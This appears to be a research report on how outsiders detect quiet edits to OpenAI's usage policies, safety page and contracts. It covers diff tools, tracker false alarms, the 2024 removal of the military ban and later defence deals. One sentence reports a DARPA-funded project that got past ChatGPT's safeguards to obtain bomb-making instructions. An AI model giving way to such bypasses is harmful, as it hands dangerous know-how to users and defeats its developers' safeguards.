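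The best evidence of motive is the company's drafts and emails from before the change, especially if they discuss alternatives that it rejected. A public explanation is also useful, but it is less reliable because the company writes it already knowing how the edit looks.

A company may decide on a change long before it edits the page, for example if OpenAI replaced its diversity page as part of a redesign it had already planned. A company might also start following a new rule before it updates the page. Dated drafts, meeting minutes or contracts negotiated under the new rule could show the earlier date.

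Snapshots also don't show whether OpenAI enforced a policy. Deleting a ban that OpenAI had never applied might change little for customers, but deleting one that had led it to turn down contracts would be a real loss. Evidence of enforcement could come from records of suspended accounts, published enforcement reports, or customers the company had refused.

Finally, OpenAI could have told customers about a change by email. An email that described the change in substance would count as an announcement, even if the web page gave no sign of the change. Researchers can ask several customers to search their inboxes for the weeks around the edit. One such email would be enough to show that the edit wasn't silent, but a search that finds none is inconclusive, because OpenAI may have written only to certain kinds of customers.

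## How outsiders compare versions and watch for changes

A careful reader could find the differences between two trusted copies of the usage policies by eye in an afternoon. People who watch many pages rely on software, because nobody can check every page on a company's website that way every day.

### How a diff works

Suppose a company's page reads "We test every model before release. We publish the results." A month later it reads "We test every major model before release. We publish the results."

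A diff program first splits both texts into pieces, in this case sentences. It then aligns them by looking for the longest series of pieces that appears in both texts in the same order. The second sentence matches because it is identical in the two versions. The program marks the remaining sentence in each version. Many programs report these two as one modified sentence, instead of a removal and an addition, because they are in the same place and share most of their words.

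Repeating the process with words shows where the sentence changed. The old sentence has six words, the new one has seven, and the longest series of words they share has six. In general, if the old text has m pieces, the new text has n, and the longest shared series has k, the program marks m − k pieces as removed and n − k as added. Here it marks nothing as removed and one word, "major," as added, which means the company no longer promises to test its minor models.

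The program finds the longest shared series by working through both texts from the start and storing the greatest length found for each pair of positions. If the next two pieces match, the length grows by one. Otherwise, the program tries skipping a piece in each text in turn and keeps the greater length.

The program matches shared text only if it appears in the same order in both versions, so text that has only moved can look deleted. If the company had swapped its two sentences, the program could have matched only one and would have marked the other as removed from one place and added in another. Searching the whole new version for the missing sentence before reporting a deletion helps avoid this mistake.

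### Tracking a page automatically

A tracker repeats this comparison on a schedule. A good one goes through six steps:

1. Fetch the page, usually at least once a day, and keep the raw copy.
2. Strip out whatever isn't part of the document, such as menus, footers and cookie banners.
3. Normalise the characters, so that (for instance) straight and curly apostrophes count as the same.
4. Hash the result, and stop if the hash is the same as last time.
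5. If the hash is new, run a diff against the previous version.
6. Have a person read the diff and decide whether the change matters.

The second step takes the most work, because every site needs its own rules. Open Terms Archive, a free and open-source system for tracking companies' terms, gives volunteers examples in its guide *Declaring terms*. Reddit's user agreement came with a drop-down list of other policies, which ended up at the top of the stored text. Twitter's terms contained a hidden paragraph consisting of the word "goglobalwithtwitterbanner." One of Facebook's documents had a link containing a code that kept changing, although the link always led to the same place.

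Rules like these can also remove too much. If a company redesigns its page, a rule that used to remove a menu might remove a new clause. Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts* explains that the system keeps the raw snapshots so that volunteers can correct a rule and extract the text again. Its *Declarations maintenance* guide also covers pages that the tracker can no longer reach or extract any text from. The tracker records no new versions of these pages, so a period without recorded changes doesn't prove that the company left the page unchanged.

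### False alarms

Anyone can read many of the diffs from ConductAtlas, the commercial service whose records of trivial edits were mentioned earlier, so it is a useful test of how trackers work in practice. *How the archive is captured and verified* describes daily checks of 789 documents from 343 platforms, with a headless browser for pages that need one. Subscriptions fund the service, and it accepts no payment for coverage from the companies it tracks. It uses Claude, an AI model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to help analyse the changes. The diffs are good evidence, but the summaries published with them are often wrong about what happened.

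On 26 July 2026 ConductAtlas marked two sentences of OpenAI's usage policies as modified. Its diff shows that the only difference was four apostrophes in the changelog, which had changed from straight to curly. Computers store the two as different characters, so the hash changed. Normalising the characters before hashing would have prevented the alert. ConductAtlas flagged three other OpenAI documents the same day and again found no real change in the wording, so the cause was probably a change in the site's typography or in the tracker's own processing.

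The sentence count is also misleading because one of the two "sentences" is well over 150 words long. The program failed to split a long list of banned uses from the changelog below it. If OpenAI had deleted "law enforcement" from that list, the program would also have counted one modified sentence, so readers could not have told from the count alone whether OpenAI had lifted a restriction or added an apostrophe.

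Most of the other false alarms on OpenAI's legal pages came from a language menu at the top, which the tracker captured only some of the time. ConductAtlas began monitoring the usage policies on 11 May 2026 and raised alarms about the menu on 23 May, 25 June and 29 June. Including the one about apostrophes, it raised four alarms in eleven weeks without any change in wording.

The service terms, OpenAI's rules for particular products, had more real edits. ConductAtlas recorded six alarms there between 22 May and 7 July, four of which concerned the menu. The 2 June alarm was for a large edit. That edit added sections on software installed on customers' systems and on a website-building feature, and moved existing language about custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that users can build, higher up the page.

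The other real edit, on 13 June, covered OpenAI Academy, a free learning platform. The new text allows OpenAI to share a learner's enrolment, progress and completion with the administrators of an organisation linked to the learner's account. An employee taking a course might want to know that. The service rated the edit "low" in severity, the same as the disappearing menu, so a customer who read only the more serious alerts would have missed it.

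### The safety page, May and June 2026

The most alarming records concern OpenAI's safety page, which introduces its safety work to the public. The tracker logged three sentences as removed on 24 May 2026 and three more on 2 June. According to its summaries, they were about safety testing and feedback. If OpenAI had really deleted them, the change would have been newsworthy.

In the ConductAtlas diff for 24 May, the newer copy still has every sentence about safety. It lacks the message "Your browser does not support the video tag", which appears three times in the older copy. Web developers include this message with a video for browsers that can't play it, so most visitors never see it.

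The count fell because each message had ended in a full stop, which separated the heading from the text below. Without the message, the program counted the heading "Teach" and "We start by teaching our AI right from wrong" as one sentence. The same thing happened under "Test" and "Share," which accounts for all three "removed" sentences. The ConductAtlas diff for 2 June shows the same pattern.

Putting the captures side by side separates the effect of loading from a real edit:

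| Capture (2026) | Video messages present? | New one-line descriptions present? | Sentences counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Yes | No | 11 |
| 24 May | No | No | 8 |
| 28 May | Yes | Yes | 14 |
| 2 June | No | Yes | 11 |
| 19 August | Yes | Yes | 14 |

The first half of the page's title, "Safety & responsibility |," disappeared and reappeared along with the video messages. Most likely, the tracker captured the page in two different states, perhaps because a script had not finished in one of them, though the diffs don't show the exact cause. An editor would have had little reason to delete both, restore them four days later, and then delete and restore them again. The words "Services agreement |" disappeared from the header of the business terms on 26 May in much the same way, so that change probably wasn't an edit by OpenAI either.

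The one-line descriptions in the third column first appear in the ConductAtlas capture of 28 May, under the headings "Deep fakes," "Bias" and "Elections." The last reads "Partnering with governments to combat disinformation globally." They were still there on 2 June, when the video messages had gone. Since the descriptions don't depend on how the page loaded, OpenAI probably did add them between 24 and 28 May. Someone who had dismissed the whole series as noise would have missed this small, harmless edit.

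ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) got the cause of the 24 May change wrong. It called the change "an editorial reorganization" and said that OpenAI had consolidated its language. However, it correctly concluded that the commitments were much the same.

Later alarms had other causes. On 11 August the tracker flagged the system cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to ConductAtlas, the cause was a change to a featured article shown on the same page, but a reader who saw only the alert might have thought OpenAI was rewriting its record of past safety tests. On 19 August the video messages returned, but ConductAtlas also captured a new set of featured articles, which was a real change. On 5 September four older system cards and addenda seemed to disappear from the safety page. The ConductAtlas diff shows a new "Load more" button where the list now stops, so OpenAI had most likely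 moved the documents behind it.

Of the 15 alarms described here for the usage policies, the service terms and the safety page, only five involved a change to the wording or the listed links. ConductAtlas does catch some of its own mistakes. It withheld a 2 July comparison of the business terms because one of the two captures was faulty, for instance an error page or a security check, but it left the summary of the supposed change online.

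### Public-interest trackers

Open Terms Archive is a shared system that any organisation can run on its own server to track the documents it cares about. Its donations page lists the Tides Foundation as the largest contributor, with about €4,500 since September 2024. Public bodies also support some of the collections. France's foreign ministry hosts and sponsors a collection of documents from services used in France, which people have used to detect irregularities in French online marketplaces. The European Commission has run its own copy of the system since December 2023.

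Open Terms Archive's most relevant collection covers generative AI and lists 12 services and 56 documents. A server in Bremen, Germany, checks them twice a day, so a change can be dated to within about 12 hours. Because the server is in Germany, it can also catch wording shown only to Europeans. But the collection began on 11 November 2025, 13 days after OpenAI's last big rewrite of its usage policies that year, so it has no captures of its own from before the rewrite.

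The Platform Governance Archive, a research project at the University of Bremen, maintains the collection and uses its data. Christian Katzenbach leads the project, which started at a Berlin research institute with help from the European Union's research budget and a Wikimedia Deutschland fellowship. Its researchers add human judgement, which commercial alerts lack, by writing short briefings on changes they consider important. Recent briefings cover WeChat dropping the word "permanent" from its promise to delete data, and DeepSeek making developers responsible for what their users do. None of the five most recent briefings listed is about OpenAI.

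An older generative AI collection was already running when OpenAI dropped its ban on military use. The law school clinic at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, started it on 26 September 2023 to study how AI companies' terms responded to new laws. Volunteers later took it over, and Open Terms Archive now lists 48 services and 141 documents in it.

One of the system's volunteers wrote a memo on the January 2024 rewrite, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024). Bai explained that OpenAI had sorted its rules into three lists, and described the new rules for people who build custom GPTs, such as a ban on GPTs made for romantic companionship. Bai treated the universal rules as the old restrictions rephrased with added examples, and did not mention the military ban.

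This is probably the best argument against relying on trackers alone. The software was running and Bai wrote up the change, but the memo left out the part that became famous. That mistake is easy to make because when a company rewrites a whole document, the diff marks almost everything, and a deleted phrase is much harder to notice than a new list with its own heading. Bai was also writing for ordinary users, few of whom planned to use ChatGPT for warfare.

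The Midas Project, an American non-profit founded in early 2024, watches a narrower set of documents and reads them more critically. It depends on public donations and, for most of its campaign work, unpaid volunteers. Its Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the group's newsletter.

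The group's best-known discovery of a silent edit involved Anthropic. *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (People of Color in Tech, 2025) credited the group with finding that the company had deleted commitments made under the Biden administration in 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company still intended to honour them.

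Watchtower also covers cases in which no text changed. Gallagher writes that in February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics believed the Preparedness Framework required, and that OpenAI responded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Detecting a dispute like this requires comparing a promise with the company's conduct, which a diff can't do.

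The Midas Project is an advocacy group that campaigns for stronger safety rules. In June 2025 it and the Tech Oversight Project (2025) published *The OpenAI Files*, a highly critical collection of material on the company, while campaigning against its planned restructuring. The group's advocacy affects which changes it looks for, and it is less likely to publicise an edit that strengthens a safety rule. This doesn't make its diffs wrong, and anyone can check them against archived copies.

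### Reporters, former staff and model tests

Most of the best-known edits were found because a person noticed that something was missing. The Intercept published its article on the military ban on 12 January 2024, two days after OpenAI rewrote the policy. The following week, Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that few people had noticed the change until then. Reporters have an advantage over software because someone who covers the Pentagon's interest in AI will look for the word "military" whether or not an alert mentions it.

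Reporters tend to miss edits on pages they have no reason to reread, and edits that wouldn't make much of a story. The change to the OpenAI Academy terms is an example of both. Reporters also cover edits late, as when Semafor reported the change to OpenAI's core values up to 17 days after it was made. Since news outlets prefer striking examples, the cases they publish are a poor sample of all OpenAI's edits.

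Former staff can notice removals that a general reader might miss, because they know what a rule was for. Steven Adler, for example, saw that the 2025 Preparedness Framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. But former employees know the documents they worked with best, and their knowledge of how the company applies a rule goes out of date after they leave. Some also have strong views about their old employer, so it's worth checking their claims against both versions of the document, as with any other source.

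If a public body has kept the documents, people can also reconstruct the changes long afterward, as Willison did with the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings.

All these routes depend on published text, but a company can change its rules without editing any page. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that looks for such changes by repeatedly testing models on more than 400 social issues and recording when they refuse to answer. The researchers ran it on GPT-4.1, GPT-5, the Chinese model DeepSeek and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which classifies harmful content. They found evidence that it could detect changes in company policy, including some that the companies had not announced. A shift in refusals is harder to interpret than a diff, though, because retraining the model could also cause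 one by accident.

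## The removal of the ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned any activity with a "high risk of physical harm," including "weapons development" and "military and warfare." The version that replaced them has a general rule against causing harm, uses weapons as an example, and doesn't mention the military. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* includes screenshots of both versions, so the comparison doesn't depend on one outlet's quotations. The table shows the main passages that The Intercept quoted.

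| Subject | Until 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Don't "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | "Weapons development" is an example | "Develop or use weapons" is an example |
| Armed forces | "Military and warfare" is an example | No mention |

### What the new wording allowed

OpenAI kept its ban on developing weapons and widened it slightly to cover using them. The new rule also bars injuring people, destroying property and breaching the security of a computer system. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Intercept that these limits apply to the military too.

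The change allowed military work that doesn't involve weapons or directly hurt anyone. Palazzolo gave the examples of helping analysts interpret data and writing code, and The Intercept mentioned processing procurement orders. Under the old wording, a defence ministry had no good reason to think it could use ChatGPT for any of this.

The new policy is unclear about tasks that help other people use weapons. Suppose an army has a model sort through drone reports and pass likely targets to an artillery unit. The model doesn't build or fire weapons, but the unit fires at the targets it identifies. Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects* noted that Ukraine already had data-analysis software that quickly alerted artillery crews to Russian targets and let them fire much faster. The old policy banned this kind of work as "warfare." The new one bans it only if helping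 to aim a weapon counts as using it or as injuring others, and OpenAI didn't say whether it does.

The old text was also ambiguous. It gave "military and warfare" as an example of high-risk activity, so a lawyer could have argued that army payroll, which puts nobody in physical danger, was never banned. Few people seem to have read it that way. Shoker, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and led its geopolitics team for about three years, describes that year's rule as "a complete prohibition on military use" in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*.

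It is unclear how much the ban restrained anyone. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and custom versions of ChatGPT on the company's site suggested that US military staff were already using it for paperwork. According to The Washington Times (2024), a manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds US military research, said in October 2023 that a DARPA-funded project had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and obtained bomb-making instructions. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relayed a WIRED report, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models in 2023 through Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft said its own terms governed the service.

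But a ban can matter without enforcement. Klyman (2024) points out in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that most companies and users aren't bad actors and may follow a clear rule. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said that many people had thought the old wording ruled out projects that OpenAI wanted to see.

### How OpenAI explained it

The Intercept did not explain in its 12 January report how it had noticed the deletion, but it had asked OpenAI about the ban the year before, so the missing words would have stood out. It also asked outside specialists to review the changes.

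Felix first explained that OpenAI wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply," because everyday users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix said a rule such as "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp, and that weapons and injury were clear examples of what it covered. Asked whether the ban on harm covered all military use, Felix declined to say and repeated the list of prohibited acts.

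Within days, OpenAI gave a second explanation, saying that some national security uses fitted its mission and that it was already working with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. It said it had been unclear whether such work would have been allowed under the word "military" in the old policy, and that the update was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions." Engadget added this statement to its article, *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, on 14 January. The Intercept updated its own article with a late statement from OpenAI on 16 January.

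Makanju was more direct that day at the World Economic Forum in Davos, saying that OpenAI had previously had "what was essentially a blanket prohibition on military" use, as quoted by NBC San Diego. Semafor reported that OpenAI was also talking with the US government about tools to reduce suicides among veterans, and that Makanju said the ban on developing weapons would stay.

Wanting simpler rules and wanting to work with DARPA are compatible explanations, but only the second accounts for the deletion. OpenAI could have simplified its rules and still kept "military and warfare" as an example next to weapons, since the phrase is at least as easy to apply as "harm." OpenAI doesn't seem to have publicly mentioned wanting to work with DARPA until reporters asked.

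### Whether the change was quiet

OpenAI disclosed the rewrite of its policies in a dated changelog entry on the page. The Independent's *OpenAI: ChatGPT company quietly softens ban on using AI for military* also quoted a company notice that the policies were now "more readable" and had "service-specific guidance." Headlines called the change quiet, and The Intercept called it an "unannounced redaction." Neither the entry nor the notice mentioned the military, so "quietly" fairly describes the removal of the ban, though not the rewrite as a whole.

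### What the critics said

The Intercept quoted three specialists, whose criticisms hold up differently against the text.

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use. Khlaaf thought the new policy put legality ahead of safety, and warned that weapons development and warfare are often lawful. The introduction to the new rules partly supports this criticism. In it, OpenAI promises users "the flexibility to use our services as you see fit" if they obey the law and don't harm themselves or others. But under the second condition, developing a weapon remained against the rules even where it was legal. Khlaaf's point is much stronger for military work that doesn't involve weapons, which the old policy banned outright and the new one restricts only through its general limits on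 harm and illegality.

Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, predicted that the change from "military and warfare" to "weapons" could let OpenAI support a military's operational systems as long as the work didn't involve weapons development in a narrow sense. The new text does leave room for such work. Suchman thought it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to a warfighting system while denying any part in the use of weapons, because command and control is part of how a weapon works.

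Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, called the language vague and asked how OpenAI would enforce it. Felix's refusal to define the scope of "harm" supports her criticism. Myers West also called the timing notable, given the use of AI to target civilians in Gaza. This is a reason for concern about the change, but no public evidence connects OpenAI's decision to the war in Gaza.

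### Defence work in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's models also soon reached the military through other companies. In August 2024, Microsoft and the data company Palantir formed a partnership, centred on GPT-4, to offer AI services to US defence and intelligence agencies in classified environments. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) noted that such partnerships can obscure OpenAI's role because another firm appears as the main contractor.

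In a post on national security that October, OpenAI (2024) summarised its usage policies as a ban on harming people, destroying property or developing weapons. It said its policy and national security teams now reviewed each proposed partnership. The uses it suggested were fairly mild, including logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm.

OpenAI's military work grew in 2025. In June, Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's federal partnerships, described projects with the Department of Defense, the intelligence community, the national laboratories and the defence industry (The Washington Times, 2025). The same month, OpenAI announced a pilot with the Pentagon's digital and AI office worth up to $200 million. In February 2026, it put a version of ChatGPT on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform for unclassified work. According to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using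 ChatGPT*, the Pentagon had asked for "all lawful uses," which would prevent OpenAI from adding its own restrictions.

A drone trial then raised the question that Suchman had identified. On 12 February 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that any use of the company's open models in a Pentagon drone-swarm trial would have to comply with its usage policy. The models were to turn spoken orders into digital commands. As Shoker notes, the assurance is ambiguous, because the policy forbids this use if a weapon includes everything between the order and the strike, but may not forbid it if the model counts as a separate piece of software.

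### The Department of War agreement

OpenAI's page on its agreement with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, is dated 28 February 2026, but the text refers to a deal reached "yesterday." The deal covers classified systems and came hours after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

OpenAI listed three "red lines" on the page: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language quoted further down permits "all lawful purposes," and its weapons restriction is narrower than the red line. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control."

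The department might be able to loosen this limit by changing its own policy. OpenAI's answer was that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they exist today. The quoted text supports this only in part. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing, and the phrase about human control has no date. OpenAI also argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, while OpenAI would run its models only in the cloud.

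The block labelled "Update on March 2, 2026" adds two clauses to the quoted contract. One forbids "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The other extends the ban to deliberate tracking with commercially purchased personal data. OpenAI also wrote that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. That assurance does not appear in the quoted contract language, and neither new clause mentions those agencies.

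OpenAI was far more open about this change than about the edit of January 2024. It explained the reason for the addition and quoted the new words.

Readers still couldn't check the page against the contract, which neither side had published. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reported that Mulligan had first promised a fuller explanation of the terms and later told a user on X that she wasn't obliged to share contract language. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said only releasing the contract would settle the matter. A former Pentagon official called the word "intentionally" a "get out of jail free card," since agencies can describe the collection of Americans' data as incidental. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract excluded the NSA.

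Some of these critics have interests in the dispute. The Intercept disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright and that Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Anyone can check their criticisms of the wording against the page, but Carson's doubt about the NSA is a guess about an unpublished document.

### The current rule

Since 20 November 2026, the usage policies have barred use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval." The previous version already barred unapproved national security and intelligence uses, as a printout from 3 October 2025 shows. That version was due to take effect on 29 October. The November 2026 version added law enforcement, an explanation of how OpenAI grants exceptions, and a link to its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*.

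An army office that wants to summarise supply reports has therefore faced three rules. Before January 2024, the policy appeared to forbid the work. After the rewrite, the office could go ahead if it respected the limits on harm. Now it needs OpenAI's approval, assuming the company counts supply reports as a national security purpose. The default is stricter than it was after the rewrite, but "military and warfare" has not returned to the list of banned uses, and OpenAI now decides through private review instead of a public text.

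The ban on weapons is now more detailed and covers developing, procuring and using conventional, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. However, OpenAI can grant particular partners exceptions to "certain restrictions" and doesn't list those restrictions. Approved customers must still follow OpenAI's requirements on human judgment in the use of force, and its prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and on evading the law or oversight.

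The Principles give a better idea of what OpenAI might approve. OpenAI published them in July 2026 with *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), after consulting staff and David Kris, a national security expert. They state that targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed," though systems that automate much of the targeting process need closer scrutiny. They don't rule out offensive military operations either. People must make informed decisions about the conditions for deploying a system, such as the type of target, the area and the time limit, but a person need not approve every action it takes.

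OpenAI described the February red lines as consistent with the OpenAI Principles, which also apply to its work for the Department of War. Read literally, the red line rules out directing any autonomous weapon, but the Principles rule out systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization," so they could allow a system with enough authorization. The two are consistent only in the sense that a contract can be stricter than the general policy.

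This arrangement also makes the rule harder for outsiders to track. The Principles are a separate document, so OpenAI could change what it will approve without editing the usage policies, and a tracker that monitors only the policy page would miss the change. OpenAI expects its decisions on individual cases to build up a kind of "case law," which it plans to share "with the company," subject to legal and security limits. It also promises to communicate changes to the Principles "directly," but doesn't say to whom.

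### What later events show about the motive

Gizmodo wrote that the January 2024 deletion "paved the way" for OpenAI's own Pentagon contract. That is a reasonable description of its effect, because a company that publicly bans military use would have trouble defending such a deal. But the deletion may not have been the first step in a plan that led to the Pentagon's classified systems.

But OpenAI could have kept the ban and given DARPA an exception, much as its current policy allows. Klyman explains that developers can negotiate private contracts that are more permissive than their public policies, which misleads regulators and the public about what customers may do. Changing the public rule was more open than making a private exception, even though the company didn't point out the change.

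The later contracts show what OpenAI became willing to do over two years, but they aren't evidence that anyone there had classified work or targeting in mind in January 2024. OpenAI said in 2026 that it had at first held back from a contract for classified deployment because its safeguards weren't ready. That account is convenient for the company, but it fits the order of its direct work with the Pentagon, which began with cybersecurity research and unclassified tools. Two years earlier, OpenAI also couldn't have counted on the collapse of Anthropic's talks, which immediately preceded the deal.

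The best evidence of OpenAI's motive is its statement at the time. The Washington Times, citing only that statement, reported that the company had rewritten its rules so that its work with the Department of Defense could proceed. The statement alone shows that OpenAI had defence work under way, wasn't sure that its own policy allowed it, and changed the policy. OpenAI therefore almost certainly made the edit partly because it wanted to do at least some military work. How much work it had in mind is unknown.

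Shoker argues that AI companies keep their military policies vague to preserve "optionality" for their leaders. Felix's refusal to define the scope of "harm" fits that explanation, though it would also fit if OpenAI hadn't yet decided what the term covered. Shoker often gave feedback on military usage policies while at OpenAI, but based the essay on public reporting alone, so it isn't an insider's account of the decision.

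## What the usage policies' changelog says and leaves out

The January 2024 entry is one of fourteen in the changelog, and some of the others are far more informative. Old entries seem to stay largely unchanged. All ten entries in a copy of OpenAI's policy from 15 February 2023 are still there today, with the same wording apart from some punctuation and a slash that became "and." This doesn't show whether the entries match the edits. Four entries, from February 2021, January 2024, January 2025 and October 2026, present a change as making something clearer.

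### Entries from 2021 to January 2025

The changelog's best entry, from 9 November 2022, gives both the old rule and the new one. OpenAI told developers that they no longer had to register their applications and that it would monitor for violations instead. The February 2023 policy is consistent with this entry, since it has no registration requirement and explains what OpenAI may do if it discovers a breach.

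The first entry, from 26 February 2021, is also useful. OpenAI wrote that it had "clarified the impermissibility" of tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts. Even if the ban was new, a developer building such a tool would have known to stop.

Other early entries are harder to interpret. In March 2022 OpenAI "refactored" the document into something called App Review. App Review seems to have been a real hurdle for developers, because in October 2022 OpenAI logged that they no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application. Yet "refactored", a programmers' word for reorganising code without changing what it does, makes the March edit sound cosmetic.

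In the changelog entry for 15 February 2023, OpenAI said it had merged two sets of rules and added "more specific guidance" on industries it considered high risk. The policy text of that date confirms this. It set separate rules for legal, financial and health advice, and required consumer products in those fields to tell users that they were using AI and that it had limitations.

The changelog has no entries for the next eleven months. The February 2023 copy bans activity with a high risk of physical harm but gives no examples, while the version that OpenAI replaced in January 2024 listed weapons development and military use. The copy is probably incomplete, since it has no examples under the other headings either, and Shoker recalled a ban on military use as early as 2021. But OpenAI could also have added the examples without logging them.

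The January 2024 entry is half accurate. OpenAI did provide the "more service-specific guidance" that the entry mentions, including the rules for custom GPTs that Bai described. But removing the military ban changed what customers could do, so it wasn't a clarification.

OpenAI explained another set of changes much better that month. It published a question-and-answer page about its new terms of use, which were to take effect on 31 January 2024. The page covered changes such as the switch from one arbitration company to another. OpenAI could have done the same for the usage policies.

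On 29 January 2025 OpenAI updated its usage policies "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws." Four days later, the European Union's AI Act began to ban certain uses of AI. Several rules in OpenAI's October 2025 policy closely follow the Act's list, including bans on social scoring and on inferring people's emotions at work or school. OpenAI probably added at least some of them in January. That would be a clarification for a company in Germany, where the law was about to ban these uses anyway, but the rules could forbid a company in Texas from doing something that local law allowed.

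The changelog leaves out some changes that tightened the rules, as well as some that relaxed them. Between January 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI began to require approval for national security uses, but neither of the two entries from 2025 mentions this.

### The false alarm of October 2025

In its next entry, dated 29 October 2025, OpenAI describes the update as a "universal set of policies" for all its products and services. This is true, but the entry doesn't identify which rules were new, and many readers mistook a rule about professional advice for a new ban.

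Law360's *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice* reported that individuals could not use the products to provide "any legal or medical advice." OpenAI denied that the rule was new, which readers can check against earlier versions of the policy.

| Version | Rule on professional advice |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | No tailored legal or financial advice unless a qualified person reviews it; no telling people whether they have a health condition or how to treat one |
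| January 2024, rules for all services | No regulated activity that breaks the regulations for it |
| October 2025 | No tailored advice of a kind that needs a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved |
| November 2026 | No building or offering AI tools that give other people such advice without a licensed professional; no suggesting that the AI has professional credentials |

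OpenAI was right that the restriction was old. The February 2023 rules applied to all users and were worded more strictly on health than the 2025 rules, because they made no exception for advice that a professional had reviewed. The January 2024 wording, taken from a copy on WiredWhite's website, is much more general, so someone who compared only the rules for all services would have found the October 2025 text more specific. The legal site Practice Source described the October text as adding "a clearer rule," which is fair, although it also passed on "rumblings" that ChatGPT would start sending users to lawyers.

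The reports of a ban overlooked the exception for advice with a professional involved and wrongly treated a rule for users as a change to the product. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) called the update mostly a change in wording and noted that ChatGPT would still draft a contract if asked. OpenAI said it had not changed how its models behave. Karan Singhal, the head of its health AI team, wrote on X that ChatGPT had "never been a substitute for professional advice" but would still help people understand legal and health information.

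The wording may still matter in court. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at the firm ZwillGen, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI intended to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, agreed that the wording shifted liability but doubted it would necessarily be enough as a defence. OpenAI did not respond when asked about its intent.

The printout from 3 October 2025 shows OpenAI's new policy with a changelog entry dated 29 October, so that date is when the policy took effect. A researcher who took it for the edit date would place the edit at least 26 days too late. The printout also shows a banner that links to an explanation and to the previous version, so readers could have checked the old text before the new policy took effect.

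By 7 November the banner was gone, although people were still arguing about the rule. OpenAI had also made a small correction that the changelog doesn't mention. In October, OpenAI wrote that it held people accountable for "appropriate use" of its services. In the 7 November printout, the phrase is "inappropriate use." The correction reversed the sentence's literal meaning, but nobody could reasonably have relied on the mistake.

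### The update of October 2026

OpenAI published its next update on 21 October 2026, thirty days before it took effect on 20 November. The changelog entry includes both dates and is much more detailed than the recent entries before it. The table compares the old and new rules with what OpenAI wrote about them in the changelog and on its help page.

| Subject | Until 20 November 2026 | From 20 November 2026 | How OpenAI described the change |
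|---|---|---|---|
| Training other models | No rule in the usage policies | Detailed limits on using OpenAI's models to train substitutes for them | Clarification |
| Children and teenagers | Bans on grooming, sexualisation and other harms | Similar bans, with more forms of abuse named | Clarification |
| High-stakes uses | No automated decisions in sensitive areas without human review | The same for "actions," including transactions and submissions | Clarification |
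| Resale of access | No rule | Services that give others direct access to the models need approval | New approval requirement |
| Professional advice | No licensed advice without a professional | The rule covers tools that advise others | Not mentioned |
| Exceptions for partners | No general provision | OpenAI may exempt particular partners from certain rules | Not mentioned |

The changes for children and teenagers mostly clarify existing rules. For instance, the new policy names sextortion (threatening to release sexual images of someone), but the old one already banned any sexual exploitation of minors.

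The rule on training other models is partly a clarification. The terms of use already barred people from using ChatGPT's output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's. The new section of the usage policies makes clear that the ban covers using OpenAI's models to score, rank or filter training material for a substitute model, even if somebody else trains that model. A contractor doing this could have broken the old rule without realising it. The section also bans attempts to extract "protected reasoning" by getting around safeguards, and it expressly allows benchmarking and ordinary software development.

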